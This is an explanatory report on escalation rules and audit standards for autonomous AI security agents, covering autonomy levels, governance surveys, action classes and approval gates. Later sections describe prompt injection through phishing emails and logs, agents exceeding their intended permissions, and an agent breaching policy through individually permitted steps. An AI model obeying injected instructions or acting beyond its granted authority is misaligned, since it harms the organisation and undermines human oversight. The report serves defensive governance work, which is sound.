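# Escalation Rules and Audit Standards for Autonomous AI Security Agents

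## What security agents do and what an escalation rule decides

An autonomous security agent is AI software that chooses and carries out cybersecurity actions without a person directing each step. It can search login records, cut a laptop off the network or disable an account, using the same security products as human staff. It usually works in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An escalation rule, more formally a decision-boundary policy, is the written rule that sets which actions the agent may take alone, within what limits, and which need a person. Escalation means handing a decision to a named person, either before acting or once the agent reaches a set limit.

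### From alert to action

Work in a SOC starts with detection. Monitoring software on computers, in mail systems and across the network records events, and a rule or statistical model raises an alert when a pattern looks like an attack, such as one account logging in from two continents within an hour or a program suddenly encrypting files. In triage, somebody decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. Investigation then establishes which machines and accounts the attacker has reached. Containment stops the attack from spreading, for example by cutting a computer off the network. In recovery, the team cleans or rebuilds the affected systems and puts them back into service.

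Security operations centers (SOCs) struggle with the volume of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Most alerts are false alarms, but the exact share is uncertain, and the article gives it as 80%, 90% and 99% in different places. Junior analysts usually triage the alerts and pass serious ones to more experienced colleagues, who investigate and contain the threats. SOCs called this hand-over "escalation" long before they used AI agents.

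Attackers have also become faster. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days, and comparable activity a year later that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. These are only two cases, reported by a company that sells security products, so they do not establish a general rate. Still, a team that needs two hours to get from alert to containment would not have contained the second attack before it ended.

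Automation changes the order of the steps as well as their speed. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* gives the example of an attempted theft of login credentials. Built-in defences lock the account and isolate the computer within seconds, while an AI agent starts searching identity, email, cloud and device records for related activity. The evidence is ready by the time an analyst opens the case, but containment has happened before an analyst or agent has finished working out what the attack was. Some of these early containments will be mistakes, and an escalation rule is largely a decision about which mistakes an organisation will accept to respond quickly.

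In that example, the lock-out and the isolation follow fixed policies, where a known pattern triggers a preset response. The agent handles the investigation and chooses its own next step. If an organisation writes a rule only for its agent, the rule won't cover isolations triggered by the fixed automation.

### Four kinds of agent

Alert investigation agents review security alerts and report what they find. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Perception platform included four agents for defensive ("blue team") work at its general release in November 2026. One of them, the Triage Agent, reaches a verdict on each alert and gives its reasons. Microsoft says the agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Microsoft Defender queue, but this figure measures coverage, not how often the verdicts are right. A companion,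 the Attack Investigation Agent, reconstructs the timeline of an attack and recommends a response, such as isolating a device.

Response agents also carry out the containment. Palo Alto Networks has one in preview that runs on its own once triggered. When it needs an action marked "sensitive", it creates a task and waits for a user to approve or decline. Blackpoint Cyber went further in July 2026 with an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

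Vulnerability agents look for flaws in software and repair them, or limit the harm until somebody can. The vulnerability shielding feature in Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) limits harm by temporarily protecting a system with a known flaw until the organisation applies a patch. During an active attack, it applies these protections autonomously. The feature is still in preview but is on by default, so a customer can have an autonomous control without choosing to.

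Penetration testing agents carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses in the systems of the organisation they work for. Red teaming is a broader version in which the testers imitate a real adversary. *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (Villamil, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, presented autonomous red teaming at its September 2026 conference together with two SafeMind models, Red Tempest and Blue Solano. The escalation problem differs from that of response agents, which do harm when they misjudge an alert. A testing agent can do harm even while working exactly as intended, if it attacks a system outside the agreed scope or crashes one that customers depend on.

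### An example: isolating infected computers

A hypothetical firm has 4,000 workstations and 200 servers. Its security operations center (SOC) runs a response agent that investigates alerts and proposes isolating any machine it concludes is infected with malware. The agent makes about 100 such proposals a month, and the firm has to decide which of them it may carry out on its own.

Isolation is a good test case because it is useful and disruptive. An isolated computer cannot communicate with other devices inside or outside the organisation, which limits an attacker's movement (Palo Alto Networks, *Response actions*, 2024). It normally keeps one connection. In the version that Trend Micro documents, the computer can still reach the security product that manages it, and a separate command restores its network access.

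So the technical step is easy to undo, but its consequences may not be. If the agent wrongly isolates a laptop, one employee loses perhaps an hour. If it wrongly isolates the server that takes customer orders, reconnecting the server does not recover the orders lost in the meantime. Blast radius is how much damage a wrong action could do. Reversibility is whether people can undo the action faster than its damage spreads, which is a stricter test than whether an "undo" button exists.

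### Five levels of autonomy

An autonomy level describes how independently an agent may take one kind of action. Five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | Who does what | Isolation at the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does the work without AI | An analyst reads the alert and isolates the laptop |
| L1, advisory | The agent recommends; a person acts | The agent suggests isolation; the analyst carries it out |
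| L2, supervised | The agent acts, but only after a person approves each action | The agent prepares the isolation and waits for a yes |
| L3, conditional | The agent acts alone within set limits; a person handles the rest | The agent isolates workstations alone but asks about servers |
| L4, independent | The agent acts alone; people review afterwards | The agent isolates any machine, and staff read the log later |

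The step from L2 to L3 matters most for an escalation rule. Up to L2, a wrong isolation happens only if the agent makes an error and a person approves it, whereas from L3 upwards the agent's error is enough.

The idea of grading automation is much older than AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. The example firm's SOC can let its agent collect and analyse logs unsupervised but still require approval for the isolation, so the agent has no single level of autonomy. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work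 as well as replacing it, and can create new coordination demands. An analyst who used to investigate alerts and now approves proposals has a different job and can make different mistakes.

The numbered autonomy levels come from driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). In an older SAE summary chart, the human driver monitors the road up to Level 2, and the automated system does so from Level 3. The move from L2 to L3 in a SOC is roughly comparable. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a driving level describes what a technology does, whereas an organisation grants an agent its autonomy level and can revoke it.

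Mohsin and colleagues adapted the SAE ladder to the SOC, also with five levels numbered 0 to 4, but their numbers mean different things. At their Level 2, which is L3 in the table above, the software asks for approval of critical actions only. In their example, it isolates ordinary computers by itself when it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before touching critical servers or privileged accounts. A buyer who hears that a product "operates at Level 2" should therefore ask which scale is meant, because that determines whether a person sees every isolation or only a few.

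They also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and human involvement is H = 1 − A. Suppose the example firm rates the isolation of a server at C = 0.5 and R = 0.8, sets both weights to 0.5 and rates trust at 0.6. Then A = 1 − 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.74, which falls in their Level 3 band.

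The formula expresses the idea that risk should lower autonomy and a good record should raise it, but it is a poor basis for a rule. When T equals 1, A equals 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted agent would be allowed to shut down every server in the firm without asking. A also falls below zero, which has no meaning on the scale, when both weights are at their maximum, complexity and risk are high, and trust is zero. A trusted agent is less likely to make an error, but its errors do no less damage, so a rule has to consider likelihood and damage separately.

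A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, the action waits until somebody approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while somebody supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody follows the action as it happens, and any review comes later. The human is in the loop at L2 and out of it at L4. At L3, the human is on the loop for actions inside the limits and in the loop for exceptions. Usage is inconsistent, even within one text. Mohsin and colleagues title their Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe its analysts as on the loop. Stating the level and who approves what is safer than using either phrase alone.

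### What the rule adds to other documents

An escalation rule consists of grants. A grant is recorded permission for an agent to take one kind of action at one autonomy level. Each grant has an accountable person, the named role-holder who answers for what the agent does under it. If a grant requires approval, the rule creates an approval gate, the point at which a person must approve an action before it takes effect. At the example firm, part of the rule might read: "The agent may isolate a workstation without asking. For any server, it must first obtain approval from the SOC manager on duty."

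Most organisations already have documents and settings that look similar, and it is easy to mistake one of them for the rule.

An access permission determines what the agent can do. For example, the documentation for ServiceNow's *EDR AI agent* lists an "isolate host" tool and an analyst's access role, which together let the agent isolate a machine. No access role determines whether the agent should isolate a payroll server at three in the morning. Permissions are still the best way to enforce a rule, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have.

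A runbook lists the steps for handling a type of incident, such as checking a log, resetting a password and isolating a machine. It may well include a step for getting approval, but it usually leaves out how much authority the agent has, who granted it and when it ends. An agent that plans its own steps may also arrive at an action through a sequence that no runbook lists, but an escalation rule attached to that action still applies.

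A general AI use policy typically covers which AI tools employees may use and what data they may enter. A firm can have an excellent policy of this kind and still have no rule for deciding whether its security agent may isolate a server.

### Audit, certification and conformity assessment

Three kinds of checking come up around such rules, and sales material in particular tends to blur them.

An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone independent of the work. At the example firm, an auditor could take a quarter's log of about 300 proposed isolations and check each against the rule by asking whether the machine was a server, whether the manager on duty approved, and whether the approval came before the action. When SOC staff review the log of an L4 agent that they run themselves, the review is useful, but it is not an audit because they are not independent. Without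 a written rule, an auditor also has little to test the log against.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, organisation or management system meets a standard. It applies only to what was certified. If the agent's vendor holds a certificate for its information security management system, that is not evidence that the agent at the example firm asked before isolating a server last Tuesday.

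Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The example firm only uses the agent, so it is the deployer. The provider must carry out the assessment, but only if the system counts as high-risk.

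## Why many organisations have no written escalation rule

None of the main 2026 surveys included a question about whether organisations have a written escalation rule for their security agents. They covered AI policies, risk programmes and shutdown procedures, and a few also covered how much AI may do on its own. The claim that many organisations lack a written rule is therefore an inference from answers to related questions.

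### What security teams report about AI governance

The most detailed figures come from SANS Institute, which trains security staff. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT practitioners, all at organisations that use AI or plan to, and from a separate group of 57 senior leaders, such as chief information security officers (CISOs). Fourteen vendors, including Microsoft and Google, sponsored the survey (SANS Institute, 2026), and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

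Of the practitioners SANS surveyed, 41% said their organisation uses generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and 39% said it does so informally, with no policy. A formal AI risk management programme exists at 36% of their organisations, and another 43% are in the early stages of writing policies. Asked about obstacles, 63% cited a lack of visibility into where AI models are in use, and 54% said there are no established frameworks for AI audits, which is a complaint about the available standards more than about their own employer.

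The leaders were more optimistic, with 50% reporting a formal programme, 14 points more than the practitioners. Bromiley reads the gap as a real difference in perception, because both groups answered an identically worded question. That is possible, but there were only 57 leaders. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on their figure would be about 13 points either way. They may also work at different organisations from the practitioners.

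Only 7% of the practitioners whose organisations use AI called their deployment "fully autonomous", meaning that the AI operates with very little oversight. Other deployments may also need an escalation rule. An L3 agent that isolates workstations on its own but asks before isolating servers still acts without approval much of the time, and its owner could reasonably have chosen another answer, such as "mature production".

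*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that AI was a defined part of SOC operations for 36% of 444 respondents, while 43% used it outside any defined workflow. A defined workflow may still leave out who approves what, but if analysts use an AI tool outside any workflow, probably no one has written down what it is allowed to do.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy, 30% a limited one and 25% none. In answers from the same poll that ISACA (2026) had released earlier, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer. Some of those who did not know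 may be auditors or privacy staff whose SOC colleagues could have answered. Respondents' roles less easily explain why only 12% told ISACA that they have a documented shutdown or override process and test it regularly.

The security vendor Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace found that 37% of their organisations had a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than a year earlier, and 52% were still discussing one. ISACA's figure for formal policies is almost identical, which is some reassurance that neither is a sampling fluke.

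Whether an organisation has an AI policy is an uncertain guide to whether it has an escalation rule. A general AI policy may leave out security agents, and a firm without an AI policy may still have a clear paragraph about its response agent in the incident plan. Some organisations without an AI policy also have no security agent, so they don't need an escalation rule for one.

### What organisations let their agents do

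Three surveys asked about authority more directly. Darktrace and Prophet Security both asked about the level of AI autonomy in the SOC. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises the Prophet Security survey, which covered 250 security leaders and practitioners. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about AI agents of every kind, with funding from the vendor Token Security.

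| Survey | Agent acts alone on at least some actions | A person approves or carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace, AI in the SOC | 14% | 83% (70% approve the agent's action; for 13% the agent only recommends) |
| Kohgadai, AI in the SOC | 43% (30% low-risk actions only; 13% medium-risk as well) | 57% (44% carry out recommendations; 13% limit AI to read-only triage) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, all enterprise agents | 66% (53% low-risk tasks only; 13% fully autonomous) | 24% (for most tasks) |

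The first two surveys cover the same kind of work, but the share of organisations letting AI act alone is three times as high in one as in the other. The wording probably explains part of the gap. Darktrace's middle answer was "can take action with human approval", which a team could have picked even if its agent needs approval only for actions on servers. The samples also differ, and Kohgadai's percentages may come from only the 100 or so respondents who already ran AI in their SOC.

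These answers are the best evidence that organisations have thought about escalation. Many of them clearly distinguish low-risk from high-risk actions. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 66% said they have clear guardrails that define what agents may do, and in Darktrace's, 74% said they are limiting AI autonomy in the SOC until the tools explain their outputs better. A SOC that deliberately keeps its agent at L1 has decided how much authority to give it, even if nobody has called that decision a rule.

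However, respondents may use "guardrail" to mean a written limit, a product setting or a habit, and practice seems less orderly than one would expect from the 66% figure. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of the same respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. In another survey, commissioned by the vendor Zenity, the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations.

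Darktrace's results also differ by job title. Among CISOs, 18% said AI can act independently in their SOC, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace attributes the gap to executives overestimating how advanced their tools are. If so, some CISOs do not know what authority their agents have, which a written rule would specify. As with the SANS leaders, though, the two groups may work at different organisations.

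Almost everyone who pays for these surveys sells a related product. Vendors of access controls benefit from alarming figures about ungoverned agents, while vendors of SOC agents benefit from showing that customers are comfortable with autonomy. Torq, which sells SOC automation, reported in its *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) that 72% of more than 450 security leaders were comfortable with autonomous AI handling incidents up to medium severity, and only 3% wanted human approval for everything. Yet just 37% used AI for containment at all, so stated comfort with autonomy is weak evidence of what a team has authorised.

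### Permissions that nobody decided on

One proposed cause is that agents gain authority gradually through tool settings. Suppose an administrator at the example firm connects the response agent through a service account that an older script already uses, and the account can isolate servers because the script once needed to. The agent can now isolate servers too, although nobody decided that it should. A later product update may add another power that is on by default, as happened with Microsoft's vulnerability shielding.

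Surveys support the first half of this explanation well. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that Aembit, a vendor of access management for agents, commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance. In that survey, 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Only 18% said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* (Okta, 2026), 21% of 306 CISOs and other security executives said their organisations use shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access.

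There is less evidence on default settings. Crowley found that 38% of SOC respondents use vendors' AI tools without customising them. This suggests that many keep the default settings but does not prove it, because a team might adjust the approval settings without customising the model.

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the Token-funded survey said they review agents' permissions. Such reviews normally check whether an account still needs its access, so the response agent at the example firm would pass without anyone considering when it must ask a person.

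### Several owners, or none

At the example firm, the SOC runs the agent, IT operates the servers, the sales department depends on the order system, and the vendor decides what the next version can do. The legal department may have views on who is liable for lost orders. Each can assume that another has set the agent's limits.

Baron presents fragmented ownership as a key finding because 28% of respondents named security as the main owner of agents' identity and access, 21% named development or engineering, 19% IT, and 9% the identity management team. Strata Identity (2026) makes the same argument from another survey, in which 39% named security, 32% IT and 13% AI teams. These figures are weaker evidence of fragmentation than they look, because they show that different organisations choose different owners, not that each organisation lacks a clear one. Only 9% of Baron's respondents said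 that agents' identity and access had no clear owner.

Better evidence comes from asking who is responsible for an agent's unintended action. In Baron's survey, 9% said several teams share the responsibility and 15% were unsure, so about a quarter could not name one responsible party. In ISACA's poll, 20% did not know who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and 28% named the board or executives, who are unlikely to approve isolations at night. Split responsibility is therefore an obstacle for a sizeable minority, but the surveys don't support the claim that it is the norm. None reports a figure for legal departments, so that part of the explanation is untested.

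Outsourcing complicates ownership further. Security monitoring is among the functions SOCs most often outsource, according to Crowley, frequently to cover nights or handle first-line triage. If the example firm did this, its agent could propose isolating a server at 3 a.m., when only a contractor's analyst is on duty. The firm would need to decide beforehand whether that analyst may approve it.

### Fast adoption and weak outside pressure

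Bromiley found that active use of AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% of organisations in 2025 to 78% in 2026. The share with a formal AI risk programme only went from 35% to 36%, even though the share of security teams with a role in governing their organisation's AI grew from 68% to 76%. Deloitte (2026) found a similar gap outside security: 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but 21% had a mature model for governing them.

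Some organisations are catching up. In ISACA's poll, the share with a formal AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security professionals, gives some support to the idea that rapid adoption is the cause. 34% of respondents named business pressure to adopt AI quickly as the biggest barrier to securing it, ahead of skill gaps (25%), older tools (21%) and budgets (14%).

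Estimates of how many organisations use security agents differ by a factor of ten, so it is hard to say how far the same race has gone with them. Mitra, in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, cites the analyst firm Omdia's finding that 65% of organisations already use agentic AI in security operations. Turner (2026), in *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations*, reports the lower figure from a survey of 650 CISOs for Splunk, which also published Mitra's article. According to SecurityBrief Asia, that survey took place in July and August 2025, so some of the difference is real growth, but much of it probably depends on what respondents count as an agent.

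Weak outside pressure may help explain why a team would leave the rule unwritten after a year of using the agent, since fast adoption explains only a delay. When SANS asked for the main driver of AI governance, 43% of practitioners named internal risk management, 24% the board and 24% regulation. Bromiley argues that internal programmes are easier to postpone when teams are busy with other work, because no regulator requires them. One respondent described the role as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

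This argument is plausible but mostly untested. Regulation can matter a great deal without being anyone's main reason for acting, and nobody has compared organisations under strict rules with similar ones under loose rules. The European results of ISACA's poll (2026) offer a rough check, since Europe has a general AI law. Among European respondents, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, compared with 56% worldwide. European organisations were no better prepared on this point, although the law may not have had time to change anything.

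Disagreement between security executives and the board may be a bigger obstacle to written escalation rules than a lack of regulation. In the Okta survey, only 31% of security executives felt fully aligned with senior management and the board on how much AI risk is acceptable. Whoever writes an escalation rule needs this agreement, because they cannot set a sensible limit until the firm has decided whether losing a morning of orders is worse than having a few more laptops infected.

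### What products and vendors can do

The weakest of the proposed explanations is that security products offer only a single switch for autonomy, which would make it pointless to write a rule that treats servers and workstations differently. Palo Alto Networks already lets its response agent wait for approval on actions marked "sensitive". The 30% in Kohgadai's survey who let AI carry out only low-risk actions must also have some way of separating those from the rest.

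Control does get worse across all of an organisation's agents. Cybersecurity Insiders asked whether organisations could prevent a risky AI action, such as deleting a code repository, before it happens. Only 9% could do so in general, 24% could prevent some actions, 35% would discover the action in the logs, and 32% had no visibility into agents' actions. The report's headline figure of 91% who cannot stop an agent before it acts includes the 24% who sometimes can. A security agent that isolates machines through one well-documented product is easier to control than the average agent in this survey.

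A technical limitation explains why an organisation fails to enforce a rule, but not why it fails to write one. A firm whose product had only one switch could still write "keep this agent at L2" and leave the switch off. The opposite failure, a written rule with no technical enforcement, seems at least as common. In the same survey, 31% mainly enforce their AI security policies through written rules that depend on users to comply. Those rules won't change an agent's behaviour unless somebody turns them into settings.

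Buyers may also assume the vendor has handled the problem. Bromiley found that 47% trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier, but 69% said they carry out AI-specific assessments of third parties. At least 16% must therefore do both, and Bromiley concludes that many of the assessments are form-filling.

The increase is large, but SANS asked only about trusting a vendor to build a safe product, which is different from letting it decide which of your servers the agent may isolate. Sensible-looking defaults make the two easy to confuse. A vendor can know that isolating servers is generally riskier than isolating laptops, but not which of the example firm's 200 servers takes customer orders, unless the firm labels it.

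### Whether existing authority already covers agents

Some organisations may have no separate rule because they believe they don't need one. Most established IT departments have change management, a procedure for approving planned changes to systems, which usually includes a list of routine changes that staff may make without asking. They also have an incident response plan that names who can order containment. Organisations that see no need for a separate rule regard the agent as one more tool used by people who already have that authority. If the SOC manager may isolate servers and is responsible for the agent, they consider the agent's actions covered by the manager's authority.

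There are good reasons not to write separate escalation rules for agents. A second set of rules can contradict the first, and during an attack staff will follow the plan they have practised. ISACA recommends building AI into existing incident response instead of handling it separately. Many organisations already extend their rules for people to agents. In the Okta survey, a quarter of the executives said they treat agents exactly like human identities.

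Rules that authorise people to act leave a lot to their judgement. A plan may let analysts isolate infected machines without telling them to call someone before cutting off the order server at noon, because an analyst can be relied on to do that. Bromiley makes this point about automated attack tests, where 52% of practitioners named preventing real damage in production as the top challenge. A human tester hesitates before a destructive step, whereas an automated process "must be told to hesitate, in advance and explicitly."

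Plans written for people also rarely limit how many actions someone may take, because human speed already limits the number. An analyst who mistakes a software update for malware might isolate five laptops before a colleague notices. An agent making the same mistake could isolate several hundred of the example firm's 4,000 workstations in that time, and the plan would authorise an analyst to take each of those actions.

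Change management has a different gap because it starts when someone requests a change. A vendor can alter how an agent behaves by updating a cloud service, without a request from the firm. The firm's own settings stay the same, so its change records would show nothing unusual.

Finally, borrowed authority makes it harder to work out afterwards who did what. Only 32% of Baron's respondents could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, and 31% said agents operate under a human user's identity. If the log at the example firm shows that an analyst's account isolated the order server, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the analyst or the agent chose to do it.

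An organisation can fix all of this in its existing documents. The example firm would have a written escalation rule if it added a paragraph to its incident plan that lets the agent isolate up to ten workstations an hour, requires the duty manager's approval to isolate any server, and names who can switch the agent off.

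## Listing the agent's actions and deciding who may take each

Before the example firm writes that paragraph, somebody has to list every action its agent can already take. This means checking the permissions of the agent's service account, the approval settings in each security product, the playbooks the agent can start, and any feature a vendor has switched on by default. At the example firm, this check would reveal that the agent can isolate servers, a power it inherited from an old script.

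The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published in August 2026, is a table for recording the decisions that follow. According to his summary for SANS, it has one row for each security workflow (a recurring job, such as isolating infected computers) in which the AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions: the autonomy level for each kind of action, the accountable person, the approval gate, the remaining risk and its safeguard, and the events and date that prompt a review of the row.

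A first matrix needs only two or three rows. They should describe how the agent works now, even if that is embarrassing, because a row that describes the intended set-up would hide the powers the firm is trying to find.

### Five classes of action

The matrix sorts actions into five classes, and each class in a workflow gets its own autonomy level. The example firm's list might look like this:

| What the agent's tools allow | Class | Why |
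|---|---|---|
| Search device, login and network records | Read | Changes nothing, but can expose data |
| Isolate a computer | Write | The agent can reconnect it |
| Disable a user account | Write | The agent can enable it again |
| Grant somebody a permission | Write | The agent can remove it |
| Kill a running process | Delete | The contents of its memory are gone |
| Quarantine a file | Delete | The file comes back only from a saved copy |
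| Email the user of an infected computer | Send | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Order a paid malware analysis | Spend | The money may be gone before anyone looks |

A send is any message to someone outside the team that runs the agent, so an email to a colleague in accounts counts.

An action is a write if the agent could reverse every change the action makes inside the system it acts on. The agent must be able to do this in that same system, with the permissions it already has and without a saved copy. If even one change fails this test, the action is a delete.

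The agent can undo the isolation of a computer by reconnecting it in the same product. Killing a process can't be fully undone, because even if the service restarts by itself, the contents of its memory are lost, and they may have been the only evidence of what an attacker did. The firm can still set different rules for killing a process in different workflows. For example, it might let the agent restart stuck print services alone but require approval before it kills a suspicious program.

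Quarantining a file counts as a delete, even though it is meant to keep the file, because the agent can restore the file only from a stored copy that the product discards after a set number of days. Granting a permission is a write, but removing the permission does not undo what its holder did in the meantime, so the row should list those actions as a remaining risk.

The test ignores saved copies because safeguards fail. If a quarantine let a delete count as a write, the row would become wrong once somebody misconfigured the quarantine. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead proposes five reversibility classes for agents' actions and lets a saved copy move an action into a milder class, provided the system confirms the copy before the agent acts. If the copying fails, the stricter class applies again. This approach suits software that can check each copy as it is made, while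 Zeltser's is easier to keep correct in a written document.

Waghmare and Sufi are stricter about what counts as undoing. Exact restoration requires that the earlier state was fully recorded, that the actor already has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They also tested a case where somebody edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the whole file from the agent's saved copy wiped out the later edit. The same could happen with a firewall. If the agent undoes one bad rule by restoring yesterday's configuration, it also removes the rule an engineer added this morning.

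Classifying actions takes judgement, and toolmakers' labels can only partly replace it. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels, for example "read-only" or "destructive", with their own classes for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. Their classes are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. A firm should therefore write its reason beside each class and ask a second person to classify the same list.

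### Combined actions, code and untrusted content

An action that spans two classes gets the lower of their levels. Suppose the example firm sets write at L3 and send at L1, and its isolation command also emails the computer's user. The whole command then falls to L1, so the computer isn't isolated until an analyst runs the command. The firm would do better to split the command, so that the agent isolates the computer immediately and drafts the email for an analyst to send.

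A script's class depends on its effects, so a script that reads files, emails a summary and deletes the originals needs read, send and delete grants. If nobody can predict what a script will do, every class of action it might take stays at L2, and a person inspects each run before approving it. This rule will often apply to agents that write their own scripts during an investigation.

The rule for untrusted content is the hardest to apply in a SOC because a security agent can hardly avoid such content. It reads phishing emails, malicious files, and logs containing text that attackers chose, such as the usernames they typed. Attackers can hide instructions in this material, a technique known as prompt injection, and the agent may follow them. When a workflow involves untrusted content, the matrix requires any class of action with serious or irreversible mistakes to stay at L2 or below, or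 to have tighter limits on its grant.

If the rule did not offer the option of tighter limits, it would keep most response agents at L2. The example firm uses that option by letting its agent isolate only a limited number of workstations on its own, so a successful injection could make the firm lose some working hours but not its order server. Read access needs limits too, because injected instructions can also make an agent search data its workflow never needs, such as everyone's mailboxes when its job is to isolate computers.

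### Where a person has to approve

Isolating a laptop and isolating the order server are both writes, but actions of the same class can need different levels. Where to place an approval gate depends on the action's blast radius and reversibility.

To estimate blast radius, the firm asks who would have to stop working, what it would lose per hour, which other systems depend on the target and how much data the agent can reach. Reversibility depends on how long staff take to notice a mistake and how long they take to undo it. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the order server, which takes 300 orders an hour. If staff need 20 minutes to notice that orders have stopped and 5 minutes to reconnect the server, the firm loses 125 orders, 100 of them before anyone notices. It could avoid much of that loss by alerting the duty manager to every isolation.

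An agent can act alone when people can reverse its mistake before the damage spreads. Otherwise, a person should approve the action first. Some actions fall in between because their effect is small but permanent, such as killing a process on one laptop, and the matrix has no formula for them. The example firm requires approval because it may need the evidence that killing the process would destroy, but a firm that never investigates malware in that detail could reasonably let the agent act alone.

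Sometimes it is better to change the action. In the summary for SANS, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. If the agent moves them to a recoverable quarantine, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, so the firm can let the agent handle routine removals alone. The removal still counts as a delete under the test, but the safeguard justifies a higher level.

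The firm also needs a default for actions that nobody thought to list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking every action in a fixed order: block what is forbidden, allow what is on the low-risk list, and send everything else, including unforeseen actions, to a person. If the low-risk list is too short, people receive too many requests and start approving them by reflex.

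### Tasks or actions

Mohsin and colleagues assign autonomy by task. On their scale from 0 to 1, blocking a known malicious internet address gets 0.8–1.0, classifying phishing emails with human review gets 0.4–0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw gets 0.1–0.3.

These numbers reflect how likely the agent is to be wrong, which action classes don't account for. Isolating a laptop because of well-known ransomware and isolating it because of an odd traffic pattern are the same write with the same blast radius, but the second is more likely to be a mistake. A row can therefore include a confidence threshold below which the agent must ask.

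A task-based scheme works poorly because one task contains several kinds of action. Investigating an unknown flaw consists largely of reading logs, which an agent can safely do alone even when the case is baffling, but killing the suspicious process at the end needs a person. A low score for the whole task slows down the log reading, while a high score lets the agent kill the process alone.

Mohsin and colleagues tested their scheme in exercises at a simulated port. Analysts first checked everything the agent did, and by the final scenario it handled most routine work alone. The mean time to respond fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes, though analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks the agent had imposed unintentionally. These results support widening autonomy task by task. But Mohsin and colleagues say only that misclassifications were "rare", and a firm would need a count to decide which tasks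 to hand over.

### Harm from steps that are each allowed

Both schemes apply to one action or task at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several steps. If the example firm's agent may isolate ten workstations an hour, it can isolate 240 in a day, more than twice as many as it proposes in a normal month. It might also isolate all the help desk's computers. Each is an ordinary workstation, but staff need them to reconnect the others.

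Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, warns that attacks through an agent's tools often take several steps, each of which may look harmless. An agent can also break a policy by accident. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues ran an agent 60 times on a task where every step was permissible. It broke the overall policy in 22 runs, but in none once a guard limited the cumulative total.

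Rules that take earlier steps into account need not produce many more approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of agents doing office and customer-service tasks. A simple gate that requested approval before any change would have stopped 18 of 29 attack actions. A second gate also tracked what the agent had read earlier in the session and requested approval before data could leave. It would have stopped all 29, with only nine more requests across 1,209 harmless runs. This result is limited because all 11 additional catches depend on treating every visit to a web page as a possible exposure.

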